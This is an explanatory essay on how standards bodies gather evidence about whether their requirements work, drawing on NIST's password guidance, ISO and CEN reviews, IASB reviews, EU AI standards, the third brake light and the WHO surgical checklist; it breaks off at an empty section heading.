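# How standards writers learn whether their requirements work in practice

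## What a technical standard is and what its writers need to find out

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or practices for common use. For example, a standard may set the dimensions of freight containers, how a laboratory handles its samples, or how an engineer measures the strength of steel. A requirement is a provision that a product, system or organisation must meet. Standards writers are the committees, agencies or institutes that draft and revise the text. They usually leave others to apply the requirements and see little of the results, so other people hold most of the evidence they need to learn whether a requirement works.

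### Who writes standards and how they take effect

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was founded in 1947 and had 163 national standards bodies as members in June 2016. Representatives of these bodies sit on ISO's technical committees and write its standards. Dupendant (2016), in *Case study of Regulatory Co-operation*, describes ISO as a hybrid because it is legally a Swiss private association but has both public and private members, and it has no central means of enforcing its standards. In Europe, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do similar work, partly at the request of the European Commission. Other private organisations also write standards. UL concentrates on product safety, especially electrical safety, and ASTM International on materials and how to test them. Some government agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States,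 write standards and guidelines too. In computing, looser groups of companies called consortia produce most of the specifications, according to *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, an essay by a long-time participant in the field.

ISO cannot compel anyone to follow its standards, but others can give them force. A buyer writes the standard into a contract. A certifier examines a product and grants a mark that shops or insurers ask for. Legislators cite the standard in a law or base the law on it. As Dupendant notes, a World Trade Organization agreement requires states to use international standards, where these exist, when they enact technical regulations. The European Union also uses harmonised standards, which the Commission requests. Once the Official Journal cites one, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the law it covers. Each route produces different records (contract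 disputes, certifiers' reports, enforcement files), and nothing guarantees that any of them reach the people who wrote the standard.

Standards also differ in what they regulate, so their writers need different kinds of evidence. A performance standard specifies what a product must achieve, such as how much force a helmet must absorb, so its writers need to know how helmets perform in real falls. A process standard prescribes how an organisation must work, for instance that it must keep a list of risks and name someone responsible for each. Its writers need to know whether organisations that work this way get better results, which is much harder to show. A measurement standard specifies how to obtain a number, and its writers need to know whether that number reflects what people care about. Many standards combine all three types, as NIST's password advice did.

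### Compliance, effectiveness and side effects

Suppose a building code requires a smoke alarm in every flat. An inspector can check compliance, meaning whether people meet the requirement as written, by counting alarms. The count can't establish effectiveness, which is whether meeting the requirement produces the intended result, in this case fewer deaths in fires. The rule may also have side effects. If the alarms go off whenever somebody cooks, residents will pull out the batteries, and some will learn to ignore the sound.

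A requirement can be widely followed and have no effect, and one that works can still cost more than it saves. Yet standards bodies tend to look only at whether a standard gets written and adopted. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* describes the usual measure of success as whether a group managed to write the standard, or whether anyone implemented it. It lists six ways for a standard to fail, including deadlock in the committee, lack of adoption, and products that meet the text but do not work together. It does not include a standard that everyone adopts but that does not do its job. The essay rests on experience rather than data, as its author admits, but the author spent years in standards committees, so the omission suggests that committees give this kind of failure little attention.

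### The path from use to revision

Correcting a requirement based on evidence from practice requires six steps: use, observation, recording, access, attribution and revision. The evidence can be lost at any step.

Standards writers can't learn whether a requirement works in practice until people apply it. If everyone applies it on the same day, there is no one left to compare them with. Someone must also observe the outcome, and a fire that never started is much harder to observe than a burnt-out flat. Some failures are hard to detect too, since a thief who logs in with a stolen password may look exactly like the owner.

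The observer must also record what happened and the exposure, which is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, such as miles driven or queries answered. Without the exposure, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell whether forty failures is many or few. Records of ordinary use, as opposed to tests, are called field data. Often this data exists but standards writers cannot get it because of privacy rules, trade secrets or fear of lawsuits.

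Once writers have evidence of an outcome, they still have to work out whether a particular clause caused it, which is hard because a product may meet dozens of clauses and its users may have changed their habits in the meantime. The committee then has to reopen the text. ISO's members review each standard at least every five years, but a review only helps if evidence has arrived by then, and companies that have paid to comply with the old wording may prefer to keep it.

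An agency that collects accident records can learn whether its standards work much more easily than a committee that only publishes text. The US car safety agency, for example, writes vehicle standards and also keeps crash records, so it largely controls what is observed, what is recorded and its own access to the data. A committee has to ask other people for data, and they may say no. Even a writer at a large government institute may be refused, as happened with the best-known password rules.

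### NIST's password rules

In December 2003 the White House budget office advised federal agencies to work out how sure they needed to be of a person's identity in each online transaction, and it asked NIST for technical guidance (NIST, 2004). NIST published the guidance in June 2004. Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote its Appendix A, on password strength.

NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* began from a performance target. At the second of its four levels of assurance, an attacker who knew only a username should have at most a 1 in 16,384 (2¹⁴) chance of guessing the password over its whole life. To check a system against the target, a designer needed a measure of how hard a password is to guess, and NIST used entropy, counted in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. For a password of *l* characters drawn at random from an alphabet of *b* symbols,

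H = log₂(bˡ),

so eight random characters from the 94 on a keyboard carry about 52 bits. People do not choose at random, however. For passwords that users pick themselves, NIST borrowed from the mathematician Claude Shannon's work on English text and allowed 4 bits for the first character, 2 bits for each of the next seven, and 1.5 bits for each of the ninth to the twentieth. Eight characters then come to 18 bits. A check against a dictionary of common passwords earned up to 6 bits more, and so did a composition rule, which forces users to include capitals and non-alphabetic characters. With both, the eight-character password reached 30 bits, and the system could permit 2³⁰/2¹⁴ = 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, wrong guesses before it missed the target.

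The composition rule was thus only one of the ways NIST let designers earn credit. But its credit was a generous six bits, which multiplied the permitted guesses by 64. Without a dictionary check, a designer would have had to require four more characters to get the same credit.

In the appendix, NIST's staff predicted that users would put the capital at the start and the punctuation at the end, or write $ for s, and that rules demanding random-looking passwords would lead people to write them down. They described the benefit of composition rules as "probably modest", but they had no way to find out how modest. They wrote that there was little data on the passwords people choose under particular rules, and that system administrators were reluctant to share what they had. Years later, Burr told Robert McMillan of the Wall Street Journal, in *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New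 Tip* (2017), that he had asked NIST's own administrators to let him look at the passwords on their network, and they refused on grounds of privacy. "They were appalled I even asked," he said. Under pressure to publish quickly, he relied on a white paper from the mid-1980s.

The standard's writers therefore lacked evidence because they could not get access to data held within their own institution. Over the following decade, hackers stole and posted hundreds of millions of passwords from companies such as LinkedIn and MySpace, which let researchers see that people fall back on the same few combinations.

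In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied whether the common practice of making people change their passwords regularly shuts out an attacker who has already captured one. They knew of no earlier measurement of this. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to pick a new password every three months and include a letter, a digit and a special character. After months of cracking, they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced for each of 7,752 accounts. For each of these accounts, they took a known old password and tried to reach a later one by small edits, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". They learned the best order in which to try the edits from four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the rest.

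With up to three edits in a row, they found the later password in 41% of the accounts, taking under three seconds of computing per account on average. That attack suits someone who can test guesses offline at leisure. An attacker who has to type guesses into a login page could get into 17% of the accounts in fewer than five guesses on average.

Zhang and colleagues had to leave out about a quarter of the accounts, mostly because they could not crack any of the passwords in them. If all of those accounts had resisted, the 41% would drop to about 31%. They also had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry, so they could not test the suspicion that forced changes push people towards weaker passwords. And in more than half of the accounts, the change did defeat their method. Still, the study establishes that the protection is far weaker than its near-universal use implied.

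The researchers also scored the accounts with NIST's entropy method and sorted them into five equal groups by score. The attack succeeded against 54% of accounts in the lowest-scoring group, 22% in the next-lowest, and 40 to 44% in the three highest. NIST designed the score for an attacker who starts with no information about the password, so this is not quite a fair test of it. But a designer who used it to judge how well a password would withstand this attack would have been badly misled.

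The study's findings are hard to attribute to NIST's text alone. Appendix A has no rule that passwords must change every 90 days, although several journalists, including Reilly (2017) in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, credit it with one. Its worked examples use password lives of two and ten years, and they include a password life because a shorter one gives the attacker less time to guess. Regular expiry was already a habit of system administrators more than twenty years before the study. Much of what Burr came to regret was therefore a mixture of his text, older custom and how organisations interpreted both, so a committee that corrects only its own wording will not necessarily correct the practice.

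The revision came out in June 2017. Paul Grassi, who led it at NIST, had expected a light edit, but his group "ended up starting from scratch". He told McMillan that the old rules did little for security and made passwords harder to use, and both were reasons to drop them. According to the blog Bentham's Gaze, the new text largely followed British guidance from 2015. Grassi also thought Burr was too hard on himself, since the document had "held up for 10 to 15 years". It did stay in force that long, but an ineffective rule can too if nobody is in a position to notice that it doesn't work.

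In 2017 NIST worded the change as advice. Operators "SHOULD NOT" impose composition rules or periodic password changes, according to the text reproduced in *NIST Special Publication 800-63*. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) revised this to "SHALL NOT", which makes it a prohibition. Operators must now require at least 15 characters where a password is the only safeguard, compare each new password with a list of common and stolen ones, and force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. NIST also stopped estimating the entropy of user-chosen passwords and relies mainly on length.

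The document supports requirements for federal agencies and is voluntary for everyone else, so its writers need to find out again whether people comply with the new text. Princeton's *Password Policies* compares websites' password rules with the advice in the research literature and reports an "indisputable gap" between them. The researchers do not know why the gap persists, but one of their guesses is that websites keep ineffective rules because the rules make users feel safe.

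### Why AI is a hard case

NIST reversed its 2004 password guideline in 2017. The thirteen-year delay was tolerable partly because people still chose passwords in much the same way. AI developers, however, replace or alter their systems within months. By the time a committee has gathered evidence on how a requirement worked, the system it applied to may be out of service, and the writers have to judge whether the finding also applies to the next system.

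Use is also hard to see from outside. The developer holds the logs, which contain private conversations and commercial secrets. A standards committee that asks for them is in an even weaker position than Burr was when he asked for the passwords, because he worked for the same employer as the people he asked. If the developer shares only a summary, the committee has to trust someone else's choice of what counts as a failure.

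Finally, passwords failed in large numbers, and anyone could count the failures. The worst failures of AI systems are likely to be rare, so tests before release can easily miss them. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, ten thousand independent trials under the same conditions have a 99% chance of showing no such failure.

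## Comments, ballots and scheduled reviews

To find out whether a text needs changing, standards bodies publish drafts for comment, ballot their members and review old standards on a schedule. The responses are the easiest evidence for a committee to collect, and often the only evidence it gets. How much the committee learns from them depends on what it asks and who answers.

### ISO's systematic review

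ISO has reviewed its standards in much the same way since before the 1990s. It describes the process in the OECD questionnaire *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*. A committee can start a review at any time. If it hasn't done so within five years of publication, ISO's central office automatically sends a ballot to all members. Each national body is supposed to consult the companies, laboratories and authorities that use the standard in its country, then answer for the country as a whole.

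ISO asks each national body whether people in its country use the standard, whether the country has adopted it or refers to it in regulations, and whether the text is technically sound. The national body also recommends an action, and the committee then decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. According to Dupendant, if fewer than five countries use the standard, ISO no longer considers it international and proposes to withdraw it, though members have 20 weeks to object. ANSI, the American member body, explains in *ISO Systematic Review Ballots* (2020) that comments sent with the votes feed into the next revision.

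For years many members did not reply. In May 2016 ISO made voting compulsory for countries that take part in the committee concerned. ISO's technical board checks response rates every June, but ISO told the OECD only that the rate had been low, so it is hard to say how many countries supported a typical confirmation. A member can still vote without consulting anyone, because ISO lets members reach their answers however they like. ISO concedes that answers may be wrong if a member consults nobody or the wrong people.

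The questions cover use and technical soundness but not effectiveness, so even a perfect response would leave a gap. A committee could confirm a smoke-alarm standard that every builder follows without asking about deaths in fires. The World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade recommends that standards bodies look for standards that have become "obsolete, inappropriate or ineffective". ISO's questions work well for finding obsolete standards, but they reveal an ineffective one only if a respondent happens to know of the problem and raises it under technical soundness. When the OECD asked about the key results of the practice, ISO replied that its standards and catalogue had stayed up to date.

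ISO tries to measure mainly the economic benefits of its standards. Dupendant reports that ISO and its members produced about 40 company case studies from 2010 onwards, and that the contribution of standards to a company's gross profit was typically between 0.15% and 5% of its annual sales. A company might adopt standards because of these findings, but a committee can't use them to learn which of its clauses work. The organisations that ran the studies also have an interest in a good result.

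In a letter to its committees, ISO (2026) announced that "stability dates" would replace the systematic review from 1 May 2027. A stability date is the year until which a committee expects its text to stay unchanged. ISO also announced that new joint rules with the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, would take effect on 5 October 2026. Under these rules, which ISO/IEC (2026) published as *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the date can be at most five years away for a first edition, but each later confirmation can add up to twelve years. Before the date arrives, a subgroup or the secretariat recommends what to do and the committee decides. National bodies must have some way to gather outside feedback, "if any".

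The new rules prescribe no fixed questions for the review, although ISO has promised guidance. Committees can therefore choose whether to ask for results, and can leave a text unchanged for twelve years without doing so.

The rules also let testing laboratories and certification bodies ask the committee, between reviews, to clarify how a clause applies. Once the responsible group accepts the request, it has four weeks to reply. The reply cannot change the requirement, but the committee must consider it at the next review. If ten laboratories ask about the same clause, the committee can be fairly sure that the clause is unclear. But most questions will be about how to check compliance, because that is what laboratories and certifiers need to know.

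CEN's *Review of European Standards* describes a similar cycle in Europe. Five years after a standard is published, CEN gives its members 20 weeks to answer three questions: what action they recommend, whether they would take part in a revision, and whether their country's regulations refer to the standard. None of these questions is about results. CEN also expects members who vote for a revision to help carry it out, whereas a vote to confirm requires no further work. A national body with few experts to spare therefore has a reason to vote for confirmation even when it has doubts. CEN doesn't review standards that Europe has taken over from ISO but follows ISO's decision, so a long gap between ISO reviews affects Europe too.

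### How accounting standards writers check for intended effects

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies in well over a hundred countries follow. Its procedures require a post-implementation review of every new standard or major amendment. The review normally begins once companies have applied the rules for two years, about 30 to 36 months after the rules take effect.

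When the board issues a major standard, it sets out the effects it expects. It later examines whether the rules have affected investors, companies, auditors and regulators as intended. It looks for flaws in the basic principles, and for benefits to investors that are much lower, or costs that are much higher, than it expected. The staff first talk to people who use the rules to find out what to examine. The board then publishes a request for information, collects letters, holds meetings and reviews academic research.

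Its review of the rules for classifying financial assets, part of a standard called IFRS 9, shows how this works. The rules took effect in January 2018. One of them lets a bank carry a loan at roughly the amount still owed only if the borrower's payments consist solely of principal and interest. Otherwise the bank must use the loan's current market value, and changes in that value affect its reported profit. The board requested information in September 2021, and respondents said they couldn't tell how to treat loans whose interest rate changes when the borrower meets an environmental target. Such loans hardly existed when the board finished the standard in 2014. The board concluded that the rules were largely working as intended, but it proposed a change for these loans in March 2023 and issued the amendment in May 2024, effective from January 2026.

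The correction was slow, coming eight years after the original rule took effect and more than four years after the board asked for evidence. But the board had found a fault that an ISO-style ballot might have missed, because every bank was using the standard.

The method has weaknesses because the board judges its own work and relies mostly on what people choose to tell it. Companies, auditors and national accounting bodies write most of the letters, while investors, for whom the accounts are meant, write few. However, companies publish their accounts, so outside researchers can test some of the claims in the letters. AI standards writers have no comparable public record of how AI systems behave in use. They could still state in advance what a requirement should achieve, as the board does, which takes little effort and gives a later reviewer something to check.

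### The European AI standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as managing risks, keeping logs and enabling people to oversee the system. The European Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC to turn these duties into requirements that a provider can implement and check. National standards bodies nominate experts to their joint committee, JTC 21, and these experts draft the texts in working groups. A draft then goes to public enquiry, during which the national bodies collect comments at home and vote. Normally they vote again on the amended text before publication, and the Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

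JTC 21 is behind schedule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main standards, of which only the one on quality management had completed its public enquiry by January 2026. The other drafts, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and bias, were still confidential. To meet their target of finishing in the last quarter of 2026, CEN and CENELEC agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. This saves months, but national bodies do not vote on the changes the committee makes in response to comments.

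An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 also postponed the legal duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). People commenting on the drafts are therefore predicting how requirements will work before anyone has had to apply them under the Act. Their predictions can be useful, as the warnings about password rules from NIST's own staff were, but JTC 21 will need a way to find out later which ones were right.

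Nannini and colleagues looked for a way for evidence from practice to reach standards writers and did not find one. The draft standard on quality management lets a provider set up an internal process for people to raise concerns about an AI system, but no process passes those concerns on to JTC 21. The researchers expect evidence of a standard's failures to end up in providers' internal risk files and in the reports that follow a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises a company while it develops and tests a new system. The Commission checks the text of harmonised standards against its request and the law, but it does so before anyone uses them.

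The researchers reached this finding by reading laws and drafts. They do not document any cases of lost evidence, and most of the drafts can still change. But they claim only that a rule is missing, and careful reading is a reasonable way to establish that.

Under EU law, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard falls short of the law it is meant to cover, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the Official Journal. A government that learns of a dangerous gap, perhaps through the serious incident reports that providers must send to authorities, can therefore act. But few governments would start a formal dispute over a test that gives erratic results or a clause that two laboratories read differently, though a standards committee would want to know about both.

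### Could sandboxes carry the evidence?

The most direct solution would be to require providers to tell JTC 21 when a standard proves inadequate. Nannini and colleagues do not expect any of the standards to include this duty. They argue that it does not follow from any requirement in the AI Act and would be unusual in EU product law.

The custom has practical reasons. Under EU product law, a manufacturer answers to public authorities, while private bodies write harmonised standards, which are a voluntary means of compliance. A company could avoid a reporting duty in the standard by choosing another way to comply. If it did report, it would be admitting in writing that a system the law presumes compliant has a known weakness. Some of the report's readers might also work for its competitors, so many companies would report as little as possible.

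But EU product law largely assumes that an assessor can determine a product's important properties when it goes on sale. The custom rests on this assumption, which fits AI badly. Nannini and colleagues point out that an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement) may behave differently after months of accumulating memory. If assessors can learn less before a product is sold, standards writers need more information from its use, and there is less reason to reject a duty because it is unusual. Lawmakers could also put the duty in the law itself, which would at least stop companies from escaping it by avoiding the standard.

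The researchers propose using sandboxes instead. Participants would fill in a common template recording whether they complied and whether the standard was adequate. Sandbox authorities would have formal links to JTC 21 and its counterparts at ISO and IEC, so that findings reach working groups while they are revising a text. Researchers would also compare sandboxes in different countries, because if authorities in three countries interpret the same requirement in three ways, the wording is probably at fault.

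Companies would report to an authority that already supervises them, which largely avoids the objection. The template looks like the best part of the plan, since it would need few resources and would make recurring problems visible. The Act already provides for a role for standards organisations in sandboxes, so the links would not need a new legal principle.

Sandboxes can supply only some of the evidence, though. The companies in them are few, have applied to join and know that an authority is watching, and they mostly test systems that are not yet on the market. Their reports could show that nobody can carry out a certain clause, or that a test gives different results when repeated, but could seldom show whether systems that meet the standard cause less harm in ordinary use. Under the AI Act, an authority can publish its final report on a sandbox project only if the provider agrees, so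 the template would need a part about the standard that companies can release without revealing confidential details of their product.

### NIST's public drafts

NIST lets anyone comment on its drafts without going through a national standards body. It published a first draft of the latest edition of its digital identity guidelines, which contain the password rules, in December 2022 and a second in August 2024, then finished the text in 2025. The second draft let readers see what NIST had done with the first round of comments and object again.

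In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to involve more people in AI standards earlier. NIST gathers public input, writes a preliminary text called a zero draft, and offers it to a standards organisation as a starting point. The first subjects were documentation of datasets and models, and testing and evaluation of AI systems. NIST has separately released a draft on benchmark practice for comment.

A NIST zero draft allows people who could never spend years on an ISO committee to contribute to a standard. It also helps a committee avoid starting with a text from whichever company wrote one first. But contributors comment before anyone has used the standard, and NIST then hands the text to another organisation. If a requirement later fails in practice, that organisation's committee has to discover the failure through its own reviews.

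Opening a draft to public comment also can't produce data that nobody will release, such as the passwords that NIST's writers lacked in 2004. But a researcher who later obtains measurements can submit them in the next round, whereas with an ISO standard she would have to persuade her national body to pass them on.

### Who comments and who is missing

Organised groups can use these procedures to lobby. When ISO reviewed ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, the International Organisation of Employers (IOE) and the International Trade Union Confederation issued a joint statement for their members to use in lobbying national standards bodies. Employers and unions often oppose each other, so their agreement was informative. But a campaign statement is evidence of what the groups behind it want, and the committee needs other evidence to learn what the guidance achieved.

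Poorer countries have less say in writing standards. In 2016, 76% of ISO's members came from developing countries, according to Dupendant, but many held cheaper kinds of membership with fewer rights. Under a pilot programme, these members could take part fully in up to five committees, with financial support to attend up to three meetings a year. A country may therefore import products built to dozens of ISO standards but vote on only a few of them. If a product fails more often in hot weather or with an unreliable power supply, the committee may not hear about it.

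The people a requirement is meant to protect rarely take part in comments, ballots or reviews. A job applicant rejected by an AI system is unlikely to know which standard the system met, or that a committee is reviewing it. Someone who avoided harm because of a requirement knows even less. Companies, however, know what a requirement costs them. Committees should therefore give comments more weight on cost and clarity than on benefits. If twenty companies call a safety test expensive and nobody writes in to defend it, the committee has learned that the test is expensive, but not whether it prevents harm.

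Outsiders also have difficulty seeing what a committee does with the evidence it receives. The new ISO/IEC rules bar journalists from meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on what others said. Secretaries must destroy any recordings once the minutes are approved. These rules help experts speak freely, including against their employer's interests, but they also leave an outside researcher unable to tell whether the committee rejected her data or never discussed it. A country that takes part in a committee can appeal against the committee's failure to act if it believes the failure harms safety or health, but an outside researcher cannot.

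### Whether faster revision helps

ISO and IEC are trying to speed up their work. Under the new rules, a project must reach approval within 36 months, with one extension of up to a year, or ISO cancels it. A committee can start a revision at any time without waiting for the stability date. But a committee that waits the full five years and takes three more to revise will correct the first edition about eight years after publishing it, longer than most AI systems stay in service.

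Revising a standard quickly helps once somebody knows what is wrong with it. Committees can quickly repair an ambiguous clause or add a new type of loan. Without new evidence, though, a quick revision replaces one guess with another, as it would have if NIST had reopened its password guideline in 2006.

NIST issued new editions of the guideline in 2011 and 2013, after Zhang and colleagues had published their study of password expiry and hackers had begun to post stolen passwords in bulk. Both editions kept the old method of estimating the entropy of user-chosen passwords. By then the delay had more to do with how well NIST took account of outside research in each revision than with how often it revised the text.

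Frequent revision can make learning harder. If a committee changes a requirement every year but needs two years to collect and analyse results, every finding will concern an edition no longer in force. The problem is worse for AI committees because the systems change as well as the text. They could keep the core of a requirement stable long enough to measure its effect, and more often update the parts that age quickly, such as lists of known attacks. They could also set the stability date for when they expect the first useful results, and bring it forward if a serious failure appears sooner.

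## Trials of a requirement before and after adoption

A committee that wants evidence before its first scheduled review can run a trial. It applies the requirement to some people or products, leaves similar ones alone, and compares the outcomes. The second group shows what would have happened without the requirement, which a committee can't work out from experience. In 2004, NIST's staff suspected that composition rules would do little to improve passwords, but they had no such comparison.

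The result of a trial holds for the people, products and conditions in it, and general adoption changes all of these. The requirement now applies to people who have no choice, rather than to volunteers, and researchers are no longer there to help. Some requirements also work partly because they are unusual, so they become less effective once everyone complies. The third brake light on American cars, for example, lost much of the effect it had in trials.

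### The third brake light

Every new car sold in the United States since model year 1986 has had a third brake light, mounted in the middle and generally higher than the other two, to help following drivers notice sooner that the car ahead is braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety agency, tried the idea on the road before requiring it. According to *Rear Guard* (TR News, 1989), the agency began in 1975 with 2,100 taxicabs in the Washington area and four lighting systems, including the ordinary lights alone.

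The researchers counted only "relevant" rear impacts, in which the driver in front was braking before the crash, because a brake light cannot prevent the others. Taxis with the third light had 54% fewer of these than taxis with ordinary lights. NHTSA then repeated the trial with 5,400 telephone-company cars, whose drivers were more like the general public. Over a year and 55 million miles, the half with the third light had 53% fewer relevant rear impacts than the other half, according to *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981). A research institute funded by insurers got a similar result with New York taxis. In San Francisco, NHTSA also tried lights that flashed to signal deceleration. These prevented no more crashes than steady ones, so the agency had no reason to require flashing.

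In October 1983 NHTSA required the light on cars built from September 1985, and forecast that it would prevent a third of all rear impacts. During the rulemaking, people had asked whether the effect would last once millions of cars had the light, so NHTSA published an evaluation plan with the rule and kept measuring for about ten years, as Kahane (2015) describes in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*.

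*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) reports the results so far. The table shows each result as a reduction in all rear impacts.

| Evidence | Period | Fewer rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Three fleet trials | Before the rule | 34–36% |
| Police reports, national sample | Summer 1986 | 15% |
| Police reports, 11 states | 1987 | 11.3% |
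| Insurance claims | 1986–91 | 5.1% |
| Police reports, 8 states (Kahane and Hertz) | 1987 | 8.5% |
| Police reports, 8 states (Kahane and Hertz) | 1989–95 | 4.3% |

Kahane and Hertz regard the last figure as the light's long-term effect, with a margin of error from 2.9% to 5.8%. The police records did not show how far each car had travelled, so they used a car's other crashes as a stand-in for exposure. In Florida in 1987, for example, cars of model year 1985 had 6,773 rear impacts and 22,959 other crashes. Cars of model year 1986, the first with the light, had 7,161 and 25,989. The reduction is

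1 − (7,161 / 25,989) ÷ (6,773 / 22,959) ≈ 7%.

This figure still needs a correction for age. As cars age, rear impacts make up a smaller share of their crashes, probably because many pass to younger and more aggressive drivers, who have more crashes of other kinds. Without the correction, a comparison of 1986 cars with 1980 cars in the same records would suggest that the light increased rear impacts by 20%.

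### Why the effect shrank

Part of the fall comes from comparing different sets of impacts. About two thirds of rear impacts involve a braking car, so 53% fewer relevant impacts means about 35% fewer rear impacts overall. *The High Mounted Brake Lamp* (1999), a critical review of the research behind the rule, contrasts an expected 50% reduction in relevant impacts with an actual 4% reduction in all rear impacts. Measured across all rear impacts, the effect still fell by a factor of eight, from 35% to 4.3%.

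Differences in how crashes were reported explain little of the fall in the light's measured benefit. Drivers in the trials reported their own crashes, while NHTSA's later studies used police reports, which leave out many minor bumps. Police reports would understate the light's benefit if it mainly prevented minor bumps, but Kahane and Hertz found about the same effect in crashes with and without injuries. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) used insurance claims, which include crashes that the police never record, and still found a reduction of only 5%.

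Some of the early estimates after adoption were too high. The 15% estimate for summer 1986 came from a sample so small that the true figure could have been 7%. For 1987, NHTSA had overcorrected for the age of the cars, and a better correction lowered the estimate from 11.3% to 8.5%.

The choice of fleets also seems a weak explanation. The telephone-company cars, spread over four regions, gave nearly the same result as the taxis, which spend their days in heavy traffic. Kahane and Hertz also found the light somewhat less effective at traffic signals and perhaps in towns, so city driving should have made it look less effective in the trials. The light is meant for the driver behind, who was an ordinary member of the public in every trial. The trials were small, with only about a hundred rear impacts to cars that had the light, so chance could have exaggerated the effect, but it seems unlikely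 to have done so by almost the same amount three times.

The remaining explanation is novelty, since hardly any following driver in the trials had seen such a light before. The effect, measured in the same states and by the same method, halved between 1987 and 1989 and then levelled off. Light trucks had to have the light from September 1993, after drivers had seen it on cars for years. The first crash data for trucks showed a 5% reduction, close to the long-term figure for cars, with no sign of a larger initial effect. However, the estimate for 1986, when the light was newest, was only 5.1%, which fits this explanation badly. Kahane and Hertz acknowledge that they did not expect this result.

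I would put most weight on novelty, but NHTSA measured only the end of the decline, so nobody knows how the effect fell from 35% in the trials to under 10% in the first years of general use. *The High Mounted Brake Lamp* argues that the research lacked both evidence for the high position and a valid theory of how drivers behave. That could explain why the trials misled NHTSA, but not why the effect kept falling after adoption.

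The requirement was still worth its cost. Kahane and Hertz estimated that once every car and light truck had the light, it would save $655 million a year in property damage alone, at a cost of about $206 million. A reduction of about 1.4% would have covered that cost, so the light could lose most of its effect and still pay for itself. A committee can do this calculation before it adopts a requirement, and should worry if a modest fall from the trial result would make the requirement cost more than it saves.

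Ten years of records also showed that the light had little or no effect on deaths, because in most fatal rear impacts the car in front was not braking. The trials were far too small to measure an effect on deaths.

### The surgical checklist

Requirements about how people work depend much more on how people carry them out than requirements for equipment do. A brake light comes on even if the driver doubts its value. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks, for instance, that it has the right patient, that it has given any antibiotics in time, and that no sponge is missing.

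In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain started a national programme within weeks of publication.

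The trial compared each hospital only with its own earlier results, so anything else that improved in those months counted in the checklist's favour. Each hospital also had a local investigator to lead the project, support from management, a full-time data collector and a visit from the main researchers. Even with this help, teams completed all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. Deaths nearly halved, although more than four patients in ten still missed at least one step. The introductions and briefings, which nobody could measure, may have caused much of the fall in deaths, or something besides the checklist may have changed.

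A much larger test followed in Ontario, where, from July 2010, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

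The figures are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist could therefore still have a benefit well worth having from something so cheap, though not a halving of the odds. Many readers nevertheless took the result to mean that the checklist does not work.

The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with roughly a tenth in the eight hospitals Haynes and colleagues studied, so fewer of Ontario's patients were likely to die. In the four of those hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. The clear fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer countries.

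Lucian Leape of Harvard objected to the Ontario study in an editorial. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes his argument that hospitals had adopted the checklist on paper, but their staff were probably not using it as fully as they claimed. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%, usually on the word of a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. These figures come from the first half of 2013, about two years after the last operations that Urbach and colleagues counted. Nobody knows how often teams actually went through the checklist during the months studied.

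Leape's objection is plausible, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some kind of special programme or training. But it is a better defence of the checklist than of the ministry's policy. Standards writers need to know whether teams will use the checklist properly when ordered to, as well as whether it saves lives when they do. If most teams respond to the order by ticking the boxes without doing the checks, the requirement has failed, even if the checklist works when used properly.

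To answer both questions, a ministry would have to observe a sample of operations as well as count deaths. It could also assign each hospital's start date at random, so that hospitals still waiting can serve as the comparison group. Ontario's hospitals started at different times over more than two years, but they chose their own dates. Many studies without these precautions already exist, and more are unlikely to settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 of them and found mixed results.

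### Trials of a test method

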